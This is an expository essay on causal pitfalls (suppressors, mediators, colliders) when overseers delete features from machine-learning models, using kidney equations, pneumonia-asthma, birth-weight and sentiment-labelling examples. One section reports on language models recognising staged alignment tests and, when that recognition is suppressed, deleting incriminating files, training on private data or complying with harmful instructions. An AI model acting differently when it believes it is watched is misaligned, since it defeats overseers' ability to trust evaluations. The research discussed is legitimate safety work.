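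This deletion included refitting the equation. Dropping the correction without refitting would have lowered every Black patient's estimate by about 14 per cent and left everyone else's unchanged. If creatinine really relates differently to kidney function in the two groups, refitting one equation for both divides the error between them, so that estimates will on average be too low for Black patients and too high for the others.

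Researchers disagree about how large that error is. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a 2024 meta-analysis, describes two of the main studies. Inker and colleagues found that the refitted equation put patients in the right stage of kidney disease about as often as before, though a modest bias remained. Hsu and colleagues found a larger bias and lower accuracy without race, and the bias persisted after they accounted for other influences on creatinine. Their result weakens the muscle explanation but also suggests that including race corrected for something.

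Both studies support measuring a different substance in the blood, cystatin C. Including race made no difference to the accuracy of equations based on it. The race correction is needed only because creatinine is a flawed measure, so a better measure makes it redundant. Similarly, if the medical-word model for the biographies had a third feature that responded to the job and not to length, the model would give $A$ and $B$ no weight, and an overseer could delete the length feature without making the model less accurate.

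### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

People who want race removed from medical formulas are often worried about different harms than people who want it kept. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* sets out both positions. Opponents of using race say that it is a social category, that its associations with health reflect racism and inequality, and that including it can make race seem biological and lead doctors to judge individuals by group averages. Supporters fear that leaving it out will make predictions less accurate for everyone, especially for minorities whose prognosis differs from the majority's.

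Neither side can settle the matter with a general rule, because the corrections in the two medical cases had opposite effects. The correction in the kidney equation made Black patients look healthier and deprived some of them of treatment, while the one in the cancer model made them look more at risk and would get more of them screened. Zink and colleagues agree that some race adjustments rest on dubious data and worsen disparities. They also warn that adding race may not help if a model overfits or if its target is biased, as when it predicts diagnoses in a group that doctors underdiagnose.

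For kidney function, the debate has largely shifted to better measurement. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*, a review from January 2026, reports that the 2021 equations that combine creatinine with cystatin C and omit race are more accurate than the older ones and differ less between Black patients and others. It cautions that the studies behind them typically left out people with cancer. The dispute continues in other areas. The 2025 review still argues that race corrections generally lack a sound scientific basis, and in May 2026 *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* returned to the race-specific formulas for lung function. Bowel-cancer models have no measurement like cystatin C to add, because a blood test cannot replace an unrecorded family history. Until the records improve, deleting race from such a model will make its predictions less accurate for the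 patients whose records are worst.

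## Deleting a feature that carries the intended signal

A mediator helps carry the intended signal to the answer, whereas a suppressor corrects that signal from outside. An overseer can easily mistake a mediator for a side cue. For example, a classifier that predicts people's jobs from their biographies gets only text as input, and a job affects that text mostly through vocabulary, style and setting, which people tend to call superficial.

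Suppose nurses write their biographies the way they write handover notes, in short sentences full of abbreviations and times of day, and one of the classifier's features responds to this style. The job causes the style (job → style → answer), so the feature carries part of the intended signal. An overseer reads the passages that activate the feature and deletes it because she assumes that prose style has nothing to do with nursing. Deleting it would have been right if all the nurses' biographies had come from one website whose editor liked short sentences. The passages could look the same in both cases, so she has to know why nurses' biographies are terse, just as an economist has to know that a degree leads to white-collar work.

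Deleting a mediator is sometimes reasonable. Professors can write tersely too, so the style may be an unreliable sign of the job, and deleting it does little harm if the job also affects the answer through other features.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The standard definitions of these routes come from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). Let a cause $X$ change from $x^*$ to $x$, let $Z$ be a mediator and $Y$ the outcome. Write $Y_x$ for the value $Y$ would take if someone set $X$ to $x$, and $Z_x$ for the value $Z$ would take. Then

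$$\text{total effect} = E[Y_x] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

$$\text{natural direct effect} = E[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

$$\text{natural indirect effect} = E[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

Pearl applies direct and indirect effects to gender and hiring, with qualifications as the mediator. For male applicants, the direct effect is how their hiring rate would change if employers treated their applications as though women had sent them. The indirect effect is how their hiring rate would change if the men had women's qualifications but employers still treated them as men.

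There is also a controlled direct effect, which is the effect when $Z$ is held at one chosen value for everybody. An overseer measures this effect when they fix one feature at zero and then check the influence of an earlier one.

Direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. In Pearl's example, people suspect a contraceptive pill of causing blood clots, but the pill also prevents pregnancies, which cause clots. The total effect could be close to zero even if the direct and indirect effects were both large.

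In a linear model, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but in other models they may not. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, and for whom neither the drug nor the aspirin works without the other. The drug's total effect is recovery, but its direct effect (the drug without the aspirin) and its indirect effect (the aspirin without the drug) are both zero.

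### A chain of two features

The same arithmetic applies inside a model. Suppose an early feature $E$ responds to words for nursing tasks, and a late feature $L$ responds to the terse style of hospital notes. The late feature draws partly on the early one and partly on other inputs, $R$, and both contribute to the classifier's score for "nurse":

$$L = E + R \qquad\qquad \text{score} = E + 2L$$

On a biography where $E$ and $R$ are both 1, the score is 5.

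| Deleted | Late feature | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 5 | – |
| Early feature | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Late feature | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | −5 |

The effects of deleting each feature separately add up to −7, but deleting both together lowers the score by only 5. The difference of 2 is the contribution that runs through both features, which the separate measurements count twice. This happens even though the model is linear. Pearl's sum holds for the direct and indirect effects of one feature, not for the total effects of two features on the same path.

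An overseer would probably keep the early feature, since nursing tasks are obviously relevant, and delete the late one as merely stylistic. But two-thirds of the early feature's influence runs through the late one, so deleting the late feature reduces the early one's contribution to the score from 3 to 1, even though the overseer approved the early feature.

A feature can also have no measurable effect until another is deleted. If the score were $2E - 2L$ and $L$ copied $E$, deleting $E$ would change nothing, so SHIFT's ranking would leave $E$ off the overseer's list. Once she had deleted $L$, $E$ would add 2 to the score. Outside linear models, two features may each be enough for the right answer, so the model gets it wrong only if both are deleted. An overseer who tested them separately would conclude that both were irrelevant.

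The overseer may object to one path and not to the whole feature, as with the pronoun feature that also helps a model work out whose job a text describes. Pearl draws the same distinction for a drug that causes headaches. Removing the drug's side effect is different from abolishing headaches, because people also get them for other reasons. Fixing a feature at zero is like abolishing headaches, since it removes the whole feature and not just the path the overseer objects to.

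### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known case comes from a 1990s project in Pittsburgh that aimed to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, about 11 per cent of whom died. They trained eight kinds of model on 46 variables chosen by clinical experts, including age, test results and whether the patient had asthma.

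All the patients were in hospital. To apply the models to the decision about home treatment, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They acknowledge this, and explain that the ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, which would be unethical. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), had made the same assumption for a model built from if-then rules. One version of their model labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low-risk, and 15 of those had died. That death rate met the clinicians' target of about 1 per cent, but these patients had all received hospital care.

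*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that the rule-learning system produced a rule on one of the project's datasets that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Neither of the 1990s papers mentions this rule, but Caruana had worked on the 1997 study. The 2015 paper explains that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. It gives no admission figures to support this. None of the 46 variables records intensive care, so the models couldn't separate the danger of asthma from the benefit of the treatment.

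Invented death rates show how this could happen. Suppose that out of 100 patients of each kind, the following numbers would die:

| | At home | Ordinary ward | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without asthma | 13 | 11 | 5 |
| With asthma | 30 | 20 | 8 |

Asthma raises the death rate in every column. But if hospitals put all asthmatic patients in intensive care and everyone else on a ward, the records show only 8 deaths per hundred patients with asthma and 11 per hundred without, so asthma appears to reduce deaths by 3 per hundred. That is its total effect under current care. The natural direct effect, with everyone on a ward, is 9 extra deaths per hundred. The natural indirect effect, which gives patients without asthma the care that asthmatics receive, is 6 fewer. These two effects add up to 3 extra deaths instead of 3 fewer because intensive care saves 12 in every hundred asthmatic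 patients but only 6 in every hundred of the others.

The asthma feature is relevant both to forecasting deaths and to deciding on treatment, but with opposite signs. A hospital that wants to forecast deaths under its present practice should keep the feature exactly as the model learned it. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says that such a model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. A doctor deciding whom to send home needs the first column, where asthma adds 17 deaths in a hundred. An overseer therefore can't judge the feature until she knows what the model will be used for.

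Test accuracy won't reveal the problem if the test patients received the same care as the training patients, because learning the rule makes the model more accurate on them. People noticed the rule because it looked absurd. If intensive care had lowered the asthmatics' death rate only to the same level as everyone else's, asthma would have had no association with death in these records. An overseer would then have seen a feature with no weight and probably ignored it, although sending an asthmatic patient home would have been just as dangerous.

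### Deleting the term or editing it

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the researchers considered them too risky for patients. They knew several ways to handle the asthma pattern, such as removing the feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried more about patterns they had not found. For instance, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They chose logistic regression instead, where anyone can read the weight on each variable.

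Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate kind of readable model, which adds up separate risk scores for each variable and for some pairs of variables. It learned the same asthma pattern. They describe repairing the model either by deleting the asthma term or by having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

Redrawing the asthma term is better than deleting it for deciding whom to send home. In the invented example, a model without the term would predict about 11 deaths per 100 asthmatic patients, when 30 would die if sent home. Deleting the term removes the false reassurance but leaves out the real danger of asthma. Redrawing it includes that danger, but the expert has to supply its size because the hospital records don't contain it.

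Caruana and colleagues suspected the same problem in the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients get care earlier or more aggressively. The researchers wanted to investigate further before removing or editing those terms, which seems wise, since a surprising effect is only a reason to look for an explanation.

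Both repairs leave the rest of the model unchanged. Each term in the model averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't shift the overall level of predicted risk. But Caruana and colleagues warn that if someone removes a variable and retrains the model, the terms for correlated variables will change, which is omitted-variable bias again.

The pneumonia data contain an extreme example. The variables include a separate entry for each of ten conditions, one of them asthma, and a count of how many of the ten a patient has. If the count is accurate, subtracting the other nine entries from it gives the asthma entry. A linear model refitted without asthma could therefore add asthma's old weight to the count's weight, subtract it from the weight of each of the other nine conditions, and fully restore the dangerous rule.

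Caruana's advice in 2022 was to keep suspect variables in the model during training, let it become as biased as it can, and then delete or edit terms after seeing what it learned. Pope and Sydnor's method for insurers follows the same order. This approach suits models made of separate terms. In a neural network, what the model learned about asthma may be spread over many internal features that also represent other things, and there may be no single term to delete or edit.

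### Features for "this is a test"

Developers of language models now face a similar difficulty when they test for bad behaviour. They put a model in a staged scenario, such as an office where it could delete evidence against itself, but models increasingly recognise that the scenario is staged. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

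One response is to suppress the features that represent "this is a test" and see what the model does without them. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes a detailed attempt. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features that had become more active on such tests during training, including ones for fictional content and for fake or suspicious content. They suppressed ten features, as well as four directions computed by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and another a real one. They pushed the model's internal state away from each direction at every word, which can go further than fixing a feature at zero.

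| Test | Model called it a test, normally | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged temptations, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0 | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0 | A few per cent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Even the largest increase left the model below its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the staged temptations.

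On one reading, these features are artefacts of testing. The model behaves well partly because it detects that it is being tested, so suppressing the features better shows how it will behave in real use. On another reading, the features also help the model recognise harm. The feature for fake or suspicious content makes the model more likely to produce the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". A model needs something like it to detect real fraud, so suppressing it could cause bad behaviour that the intact model would never show, in testing or in real use.

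As a control, Anthropic suppressed ten random features at the same strength. The model mentioned tests somewhat less often but took no misaligned actions, so the results don't come from just any disturbance of that size. But the control can't show which of the two readings is right, because a random feature is unlikely to have much to do with either tests or harm. The control also wasn't matched in strength to the four directions from pairs of prompts.

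Those four directions are better evidence for the first reading. The prompts behind them don't mention good or bad behaviour, yet suppressing some of the directions also led to misconduct. Anthropic thinks it's unlikely that its features and directions mix test recognition with ethics, but says it can't rule this out.

The transcripts give mixed evidence. In one, the model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the model may have stopped considering the ethics of its actions, or that the suppression may simply have damaged its reasoning. In another, with the feature for suspicious content suppressed, the model trained a system on private user data while stating that this broke the rules. It still recognised the violation, which counts against the simplest version of the damaged-reasoning explanation.

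Anthropic also offers an intermediate explanation, that noticing a test may remind the model of its ethical principles, with no strategy involved. The feature would then mediate good behaviour, but only in situations that look like tests. In Anthropic's longer simulated conversations, the misconduct that suppression produced was mostly passive compliance with harmful instructions, and the model didn't start pursuing bad goals of its own. That fits a missing reminder or weaker suspicion better than a hidden plan. A control for the second reading would suppress the same features and ask the model whether the actions in the scenarios were wrong.

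Later results vary by model. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a series of online notes, Hua reports that similar suppression in Claude Opus 4.5 reduced mentions of testing but had little effect on misaligned behaviour. Hua guesses that training had made the model less dependent on thoughts of being tested as a reminder to do the right thing. A commenter objected that suppression might act on a mixture of traits, including the model's willingness to say controversial things, so fewer mentions of tests needn't mean less awareness of them.

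*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing test recognition in two models did not increase self-preserving answers. The researchers could not suppress it in Claude Haiku 4.5, which mentioned testing most often, in 42.6 per cent of cases, and had a low rate of self-preserving answers. That low rate could therefore reflect either the model's real tendencies or its recognition of the test. By contrast, Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that suppressing test recognition in Claude Mythos Preview increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse.

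Other internal features of that model are ambiguous too. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) argues that two accounts fit the published results on the model's "emotion vectors", directions that Anthropic associates with emotion concepts. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5's internal states largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

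All these edits are temporary and serve to measure behaviour, so a developer can tolerate some uncertainty about what else a feature carries, as long as she treats the result as a rough guide. An overseer might delete the same features permanently, reasoning that whether a scene is staged should be irrelevant to how a model acts. That would be riskier, because if the second reading is even partly right, she would be releasing a model that is worse at recognising fraud.

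## Colliders in the training data and in what the overseer is shown

Suppressors and mediators are useful because of connections that already exist in the world or inside the model. In the biographies experiment, by contrast, the researchers created the gender cue when they chose which biographies to keep. Whether a biography was included in the training set depended on both the person's gender and the person's job, so inclusion was a collider, and training only on the included biographies held it fixed.

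### How sampling made gender a cue

Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so gender and job are uncorrelated. Someone then keeps every male professor and every female nurse but only a fraction $k$ of each of the other two groups. Now $1/(1+k)$ of the remaining women are nurses, and the correlation between gender and job is $(1-k)/(1+k)$.

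| Fraction kept of female professors and male nurses | Nurses among the remaining women | Correlation of gender and job |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 0 |
| One half | 67% | 0.33 |
| One fifth | 83% | 0.67 |
| One twentieth | 95% | 0.90 |
| None | 100% | 1 |

If one fifth of the female professors are kept, 20 remain for every 100 female nurses, so 83 per cent of the women are nurses. Marks and colleagues kept no female professors, which makes the correlation perfect.

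A more general rule covers any way of choosing examples. Let $s$ be the chance that a biography from a given group is kept, with F and M for women and men and N and P for nurses and professors. The odds ratio, meaning a woman's odds of being a nurse divided by a man's, changes by a fixed factor:

$$\mathrm{OR}_{\text{kept}} = \mathrm{OR}_{\text{all}} \times \frac{s_{FN}\, s_{MP}}{s_{FP}\, s_{MN}}$$

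Keeping one fifth of the two unwanted groups multiplies the odds ratio by 25. But if someone discards half of the women at random and then, separately, half of the nurses, the four groups' chances of being kept are 1/4, 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and the factor is 1. Gender still doesn't predict the job, even though both influenced which biographies were kept. Sampling creates a cue only when the chance of inclusion depends on the combination of gender and job beyond the separate effect of each.

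Anything correlated with gender also becomes correlated with the job. If a word has a correlation of 0.3 with gender and no other link to the job, its correlation with the job is 0.2 when $k$ is one fifth and 0.3 when $k$ is zero. This may help explain why the overseers judged so many of the influential features in Pythia (55 of 67) to be irrelevant.

### When deletion is the right remedy

The researchers measured the model's accuracy on a balanced test set, in which gender and job were unrelated. Deleting the gender features therefore stopped the model from relying on an association that was absent from the test data. This is close to the most favourable case possible for deletion.

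Even when a cue comes from sampling, a developer can sometimes correct for it without deleting any features. If one fifth of the female professors and male nurses remain, a developer who knows this can count each of them five times in training, which restores the four equal groups. The estimates become noisier, because a few biographies then carry a lot of weight. This correction is impossible in the SHIFT experiment, where no female professors or male nurses remain.

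Outside the test set, gender and nursing are associated. In the invented population from earlier, 90 of 100 nurses and 40 of 100 professors are women. If the other words in a biography give no evidence about the job, the probability that its subject is a nurse is 69 per cent for a woman and 14 per cent for a man. A classifier without gender must assign 50 per cent to both, which is a worse prediction. Only part of the gender cue in this population came from sampling, but deleting gender removes the whole cue.

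Correlations that arise in other ways need other remedies. A first name favoured by wealthy families will probably keep predicting who becomes a professor, and a length feature that corrects a word count should stay. The training data may look the same in each case. A set in which 83 per cent of the women are nurses could be what remains after someone removed biographies from four equal groups, or it could be the complete staff list of a teaching hospital. An overseer can't tell which by reading features, so she has to find out how the biographies were collected.

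### Light babies and mothers who smoke

Even careful researchers can misread a pattern of this kind. In 1971 Jacob Yerushalmy, a researcher at Berkeley, published a study of about 13,000 babies born near San Francisco in the 1960s. Downey's *Causation, Collision, and Confusion* reviews its figures. Smokers were about twice as likely as non-smokers to have a baby under 2,500 grams, and babies that light died within a month far more often than heavier ones (174 per thousand against 7.8). Yet among the light babies, the death rate was 114 per thousand for those of smokers and 218 for those of non-smokers. Yerushalmy concluded that the findings were evidence against the idea that smoking interferes with fetal development.

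In 2006 the epidemiologist Sonia Hernández-Díaz and her colleagues explained the pattern as collider bias. Smoking can make a baby light, but so can a birth defect, which is much more dangerous:

$$\text{smoking} \to \text{low weight} \leftarrow \text{birth defect} \to \text{death}$$

Smoking is a comparatively harmless cause of low birth weight, so among light babies, those born to smokers are less likely to have a defect. Invented figures for 1,000 births in each group show that this can hide smoking's harm.

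| | Non-smokers | Smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Light babies | 100 | 200 |
| Light babies with a birth defect | 20 | 20 |
| Deaths among those with a defect | 10 | 10 |
| Deaths among the other light babies | 2 of 80 | 9 of 180 |
| Death rate among all light babies | 12% | 9.5% |

In this example, smoking doubles the death rate of light babies without a defect, from 2.5 to 5 per cent, and doesn't lower the risk for any baby. Smokers' light babies still have a lower death rate overall because a smaller share of them have defects. Yerushalmy's own data contained evidence for this explanation. Among light babies, 147 per thousand of the non-smokers' had birth defects, against 72 per thousand of the smokers'. He also found that short mothers' light babies died about half as often as those of tall mothers. He thought this similar pattern made a biological explanation reasonable, but it should have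 made him suspect the comparison.

Downey reanalyses the roughly 3 million American births from 1991 that Hernández-Díaz and her colleagues used. In the first year of life, 11.9 per thousand of the smokers' babies died, compared with 7.7 of the non-smokers'. Among babies under 2,500 grams the order reversed, with 60.1 deaths per thousand for smokers' babies and 74.9 for non-smokers'. Downey then leaves out babies with recorded birth defects and finds that smokers' babies between 1,000 and 2,500 grams died 8 per cent more often. But this range also excludes babies under 1,000 grams, who were in the earlier comparison, so the change can't be attributed to the defects alone. His comparison within narrower weight bands is a fairer test. Smokers' babies had done better in all four bands between 1,000 and 2,000 grams. Without the babies with recorded defects, they did worse in two of the bands,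 and their advantage shrank in the other two. So defects explain part of the pattern, and causes missing from the records would have to explain the rest.

How strong would such causes have to be? Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, describe an upper limit on the bias. If a hidden cause multiplies both the risk of low weight and the risk of death by $r$, for smokers and non-smokers alike, it can distort the risk ratio by a factor of at most

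$$\left(\frac{r^2}{2r-1}\right)^2$$

In Yerushalmy's data, a mother's smoking appeared to multiply a low-birth-weight baby's risk of death by 0.52. A harmless exposure could look that protective only if $r$ were at least 2.1, and a serious birth defect easily exceeds that.

The collider explanation has not settled every case of this kind. Pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, likewise seems to protect babies once analysts account for premature birth. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* (Loh and Ananth, 2025) estimates from data on 203,990 births that pre-eclampsia cut deaths by 40 per cent through routes other than prematurity. The apparent protection persisted after adjustment for three further complications, and an unmeasured cause would need a strong influence on mortality to explain it away. Some epidemiologists prefer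 to calculate death rates among all fetuses still at risk instead of among births. According to *Towards a unified perinatal theory*, this makes the paradox disappear.

### M-bias and the dispute over its size

Low birth weight comes after smoking, so a cautious analyst might have been wary of it. M-bias involves a variable that comes before the treatment and looks like an ordinary background characteristic. The statistician Donald Rubin had discussed the effect of smoking on lung cancer, with seat-belt use as one of the background variables. Pearl objected that seat-belt use may reflect two separate attitudes, one to social norms, which also affects smoking, and one to health and safety, which also affects the risk of cancer:

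$$\text{smoking} \leftarrow \text{norms} \to \text{seat belts} \leftarrow \text{health} \to \text{cancer}$$

The graph has the shape of an M when the attitudes are drawn on top. If the two attitudes are unrelated, the path between smoking and cancer is closed until the analyst adjusts for seat belt use. Among people who wear seat belts, those who care little for norms tend to care about their health, so smoking and cancer become associated through the attitudes.

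Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, worked out how much this matters in linear models. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of the arrows from norms to smoking and to seat belts, and $c$ and $d$ those from health to seat belts and to cancer. With all variables scaled to a variance of one and no true effect of smoking, adjusting for seat belts produces a false effect of

$$-\frac{abcd}{1-(ab)^2}$$

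A product of four numbers below one is usually tiny. If every arrow has a strength of 0.2, the bias is −0.0016, and at 0.3 it is −0.0082. The bias then grows quickly, to about −0.15 at 0.6 and −1/3 at 0.71, where the two attitudes completely determine seat-belt use.

Ding and Miratrix also doubted that the exact M shape is common. Income and family background probably influence both attitudes, in which case adjusting for seat-belt use removes some of the confounding. With a correlation of 0.2 between the attitudes and every arrow at 0.2, adjustment reduces the bias by more than a quarter. If the attitudes are unrelated but seat-belt use, or a variable in its place, directly affects both smoking and cancer at 0.2, adjustment shrinks the bias from 0.056 to −0.0017. They concluded that adjusting for everything that precedes the treatment is reasonable except in extreme cases.

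In *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, Pearl (2015) accepted the analysis but rejected the conclusion. He compared the bias that adjustment creates in an exact M with the bias that correlated attitudes would cause without adjustment. By his formula, the first is 20 to 30 per cent of the second when the correlations are between 0.2 and 0.3, and 69 to 92 per cent when they are between 0.6 and 0.7. (The percentages he printed are higher, up to 137, but they don't follow from the formula.) He added that if the two attitudes are positively correlated but affect seat-belt use in opposite directions, the two biases reinforce each other and adjustment increases the bias.

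In *Reply to Professor Pearl's Comment* (2015), Ding and Miratrix said it was fairer to compare adjusting with not adjusting in the same graph. With all correlations at 0.2 and the worst combination of signs, they estimated the increase in bias at about 17 per cent, though their formula gives 13. They conceded that M-bias can be large if the signs are unfavourable or the system is close to deterministic, but argued that both are rare in the social sciences.

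Thoemmes (2015), in *M-bias, Butterfly Bias, and Butterfly Bias with Correlated Causes*, tried millions of combinations of strengths and signs. With correlated hidden causes, adjusting made little difference in 81 per cent of combinations, made things clearly worse in 13 per cent and clearly better in 6 per cent. When the variable was also a direct common cause of treatment and outcome, adjusting was clearly better in 62.5 per cent and clearly worse in 5 per cent. These percentages count settings on a grid, and nobody knows how often each setting occurs in real life. Still, they favour Pearl's side in the first case and Ding and Miratrix's in the second.

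Keeping a feature in a model during training corresponds to adjusting for it, so an overseer could in principle delete a feature to avoid M-bias. Given these numbers, that would seldom be worthwhile. The exception for nearly deterministic systems deserves more attention, because the rules that decide which features an overseer sees are often completely deterministic.

### A contrast that the list creates

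The experiments on SHIFT did not test whether collider bias affects the overseer's own evidence; that it does is an inference from the arithmetic of selection. Suppose a model has 100 features. Half are necessary for recognising professions, half look gendered, and the two properties are independent. The overseer's list includes every feature with at least one of these properties.

| | Model needs it | Model can do without it | Share needed, all features | Share needed, on the list |
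|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks gendered | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| Doesn't look gendered | 25 | 25 (not listed) | 50% | 100% |

The list has 75 features. Half of the gendered-looking ones are needed, and so are all the others, which gives a correlation of −0.5 between looking gendered and being needed. An overseer who learned this from trial deletions might well conclude that gendered-looking features are more likely to be dispensable, even though the two properties are uncorrelated across all the model's features.

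The figure for the features that don't look gendered misleads her. Those features are all needed, because a feature that doesn't look gendered gets on the list only if it is needed. The figure for the gendered-looking features is correct, and she can rely on it when deciding about one of them. She goes wrong if she treats the difference between the two figures as a fact about how the model works, and then uses it to judge features that were never on the list or writes it into the instructions for a language model that will do the judging.

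The list can also reverse a real relation. Suppose gendered features tend to be needed, as with the neurons in the Pythia experiment that mattered for both gender and profession. Say 40 features have both properties, 10 look gendered but aren't needed, 10 are needed but don't look gendered, and 40 have neither property. Then 80 per cent of the gendered-looking features are needed, against 20 per cent of the rest. The list leaves out the 40 features with neither property, so 100 per cent of the other features on it are needed, against 80 per cent of the gendered-looking ones. The overseer would believe that gendered features are safer to delete, when they are actually four times as likely to be needed.

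Real autoencoders have so many features that both properties would be rare. If 1 in 100 features is needed and, independently, 1 in 100 looks gendered, then 99 per cent of the gendered-looking features on the list are dispensable. Her deletions would nearly always be harmless, and she could easily credit this to her skill at recognising gendered features. Deleting features at random would be just as harmless, and Marks and colleagues found roughly this when they tried it.

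### Largest effects, strongest activations and errors

SHIFT lists a feature if deleting it changes the loss by more than some threshold. On the sampled biographies, a feature can lower the loss by helping to recognise the job or by revealing gender. If these two contributions roughly add up, the rule resembles the either-or list. Suppose each contribution is 0, 1 or 2, all nine combinations are equally common, and a feature needs a total of at least 2 to be listed. Among listed features, the average job contribution is then 2 when the gender contribution is 0, 1.5 when it is 1, and 1 when it is 2. Among all features, the average job contribution is 1 whatever the gender contribution.

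This probably did little harm in the original experiment. The overseers judged each feature by reading passages and had no separate measure of how much it helped with the task, so they had no false contrast to learn from. Measuring effects on the sampled biographies even helped them, because on a balanced set, deleting a gender feature would raise the loss on some biographies and lower it on others, and the average could hide much of the feature's influence.

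A list based on one property alone does not create the contrast. If someone picks features only by how gendered they are, the factor in the odds-ratio formula is 1, and among gendered-looking features, needed ones are as common on the list as off it. This holds only if the job doesn't affect the measure of gender. In the sampled biographies, a feature for hospital wards also correlates with being a woman, so ranking features by that correlation would reintroduce the collider.

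Showing the overseer the passages that activate a feature most strongly selects among passages rather than features, and it distorts her idea of what the feature responds to. Suppose a feature's activation is 1 on passages with either a female pronoun or a medical word, 2 on passages with both, and 0 on the rest. If she sees every passage that scores at least 1, pronouns and medical words will seem negatively correlated, and she may think the feature has two unrelated meanings. If she sees only passages that score 2, she won't see this false contrast, but she may wrongly call it a feature for female nurses because she never sees a pronoun or a medical word alone. The second case is closer to SHIFT, where the overseers looked at the passages with the highest activations.

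Lists made from errors are the worst of the three. Whether an answer is wrong depends on both the answer and the true label, so an error is a common effect of the two. Suppose a classifier says "nurse" exactly when a feature for hospital wards is active, which happens for 90 of 100 nurses and 10 of 100 professors. The classifier is right 90 per cent of the time, and its 20 errors are the 10 professors with the feature and the 10 nurses without it. Someone who looked only at the errors would find the feature active on every professor and on no nurse, and would delete the classifier's best feature.

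She would see the same thing in a classifier that relied on female pronouns and made its errors on female professors and male nurses. She can't tell a good feature from a bad one by looking only at the errors, but she can by looking at the full set, where the ward feature is active on 90 per cent of nurses and 10 per cent of professors, and the pronoun feature is active on half of each. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they study only people who died or fell ill, and *Collider and reporting biases involved in the analyses of cause of death* advises considering collider bias in every such study.

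An overseer can still draw one limited inference from the errors alone. In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (2019), an early version of their guide, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl point out that selecting on an effect of the outcome distorts the size of an effect but cannot create one where the true effect is zero. Similarly, a feature that is unrelated to both the label and the classifier's answer stays unrelated to them among the errors. If the overseer finds a strong pattern in the feature among the errors, the feature is related to the label or the classifier's answer, but she also needs the classifier's correct answers to know whether the feature was helping.

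## How well people judge which features matter

An overseer who understands suppressors, mediators and colliders may still misjudge a particular feature. Only experiments can show how often this happens, and few researchers have observed people choosing which features to remove. The overseers in the SHIFT experiment chose well, but gender was an easy cue to spot and nobody scored their choices individually. Three studies from 2019 to 2022 give a fuller picture. Their models are long out of date, but their evidence about how people judge features is still relevant. In the earliest study, deleting the features people chose did not improve the model, while in the other two it mostly did.

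### Words and scores in film reviews

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, asked 100 crowdworkers to help a model tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Each worker saw 56 words, one at a time, and marked each as relevant or irrelevant. Each word appeared with ten snippets from reviews and two scores, which showed how well the model would do with and without the word. The researchers had invented the scores, though the workers believed they came from a real model. Good and bad scores appeared equally often with emotional and neutral words. For "amazing", the score was 52 with the word and 94 without it.

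The researchers then fitted an equation for the probability $p$ that a worker calls a word relevant:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.301 + 1.061\,S + 3.464\,P - 0.621\,SP$$

$P$ is how emotional the word is, whether positive or negative, according to a dictionary, and $S$ is the difference between the two scores. Both are rescaled. The workers relied about three times as heavily on the word's apparent meaning as on the scores. If $P$ and $S$ each have a maximum of 1, the equation gives "amazing" an 86 per cent chance of being called relevant despite its very poor score, compared with only 44 per cent for a neutral word with the best possible score.

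Workers took longer when the word and the score disagreed, so they had noticed the conflict. Siding with the word wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the instructions warned that the scores could be wrong. Workers who thought the scores were less accurate also rated them as less important.

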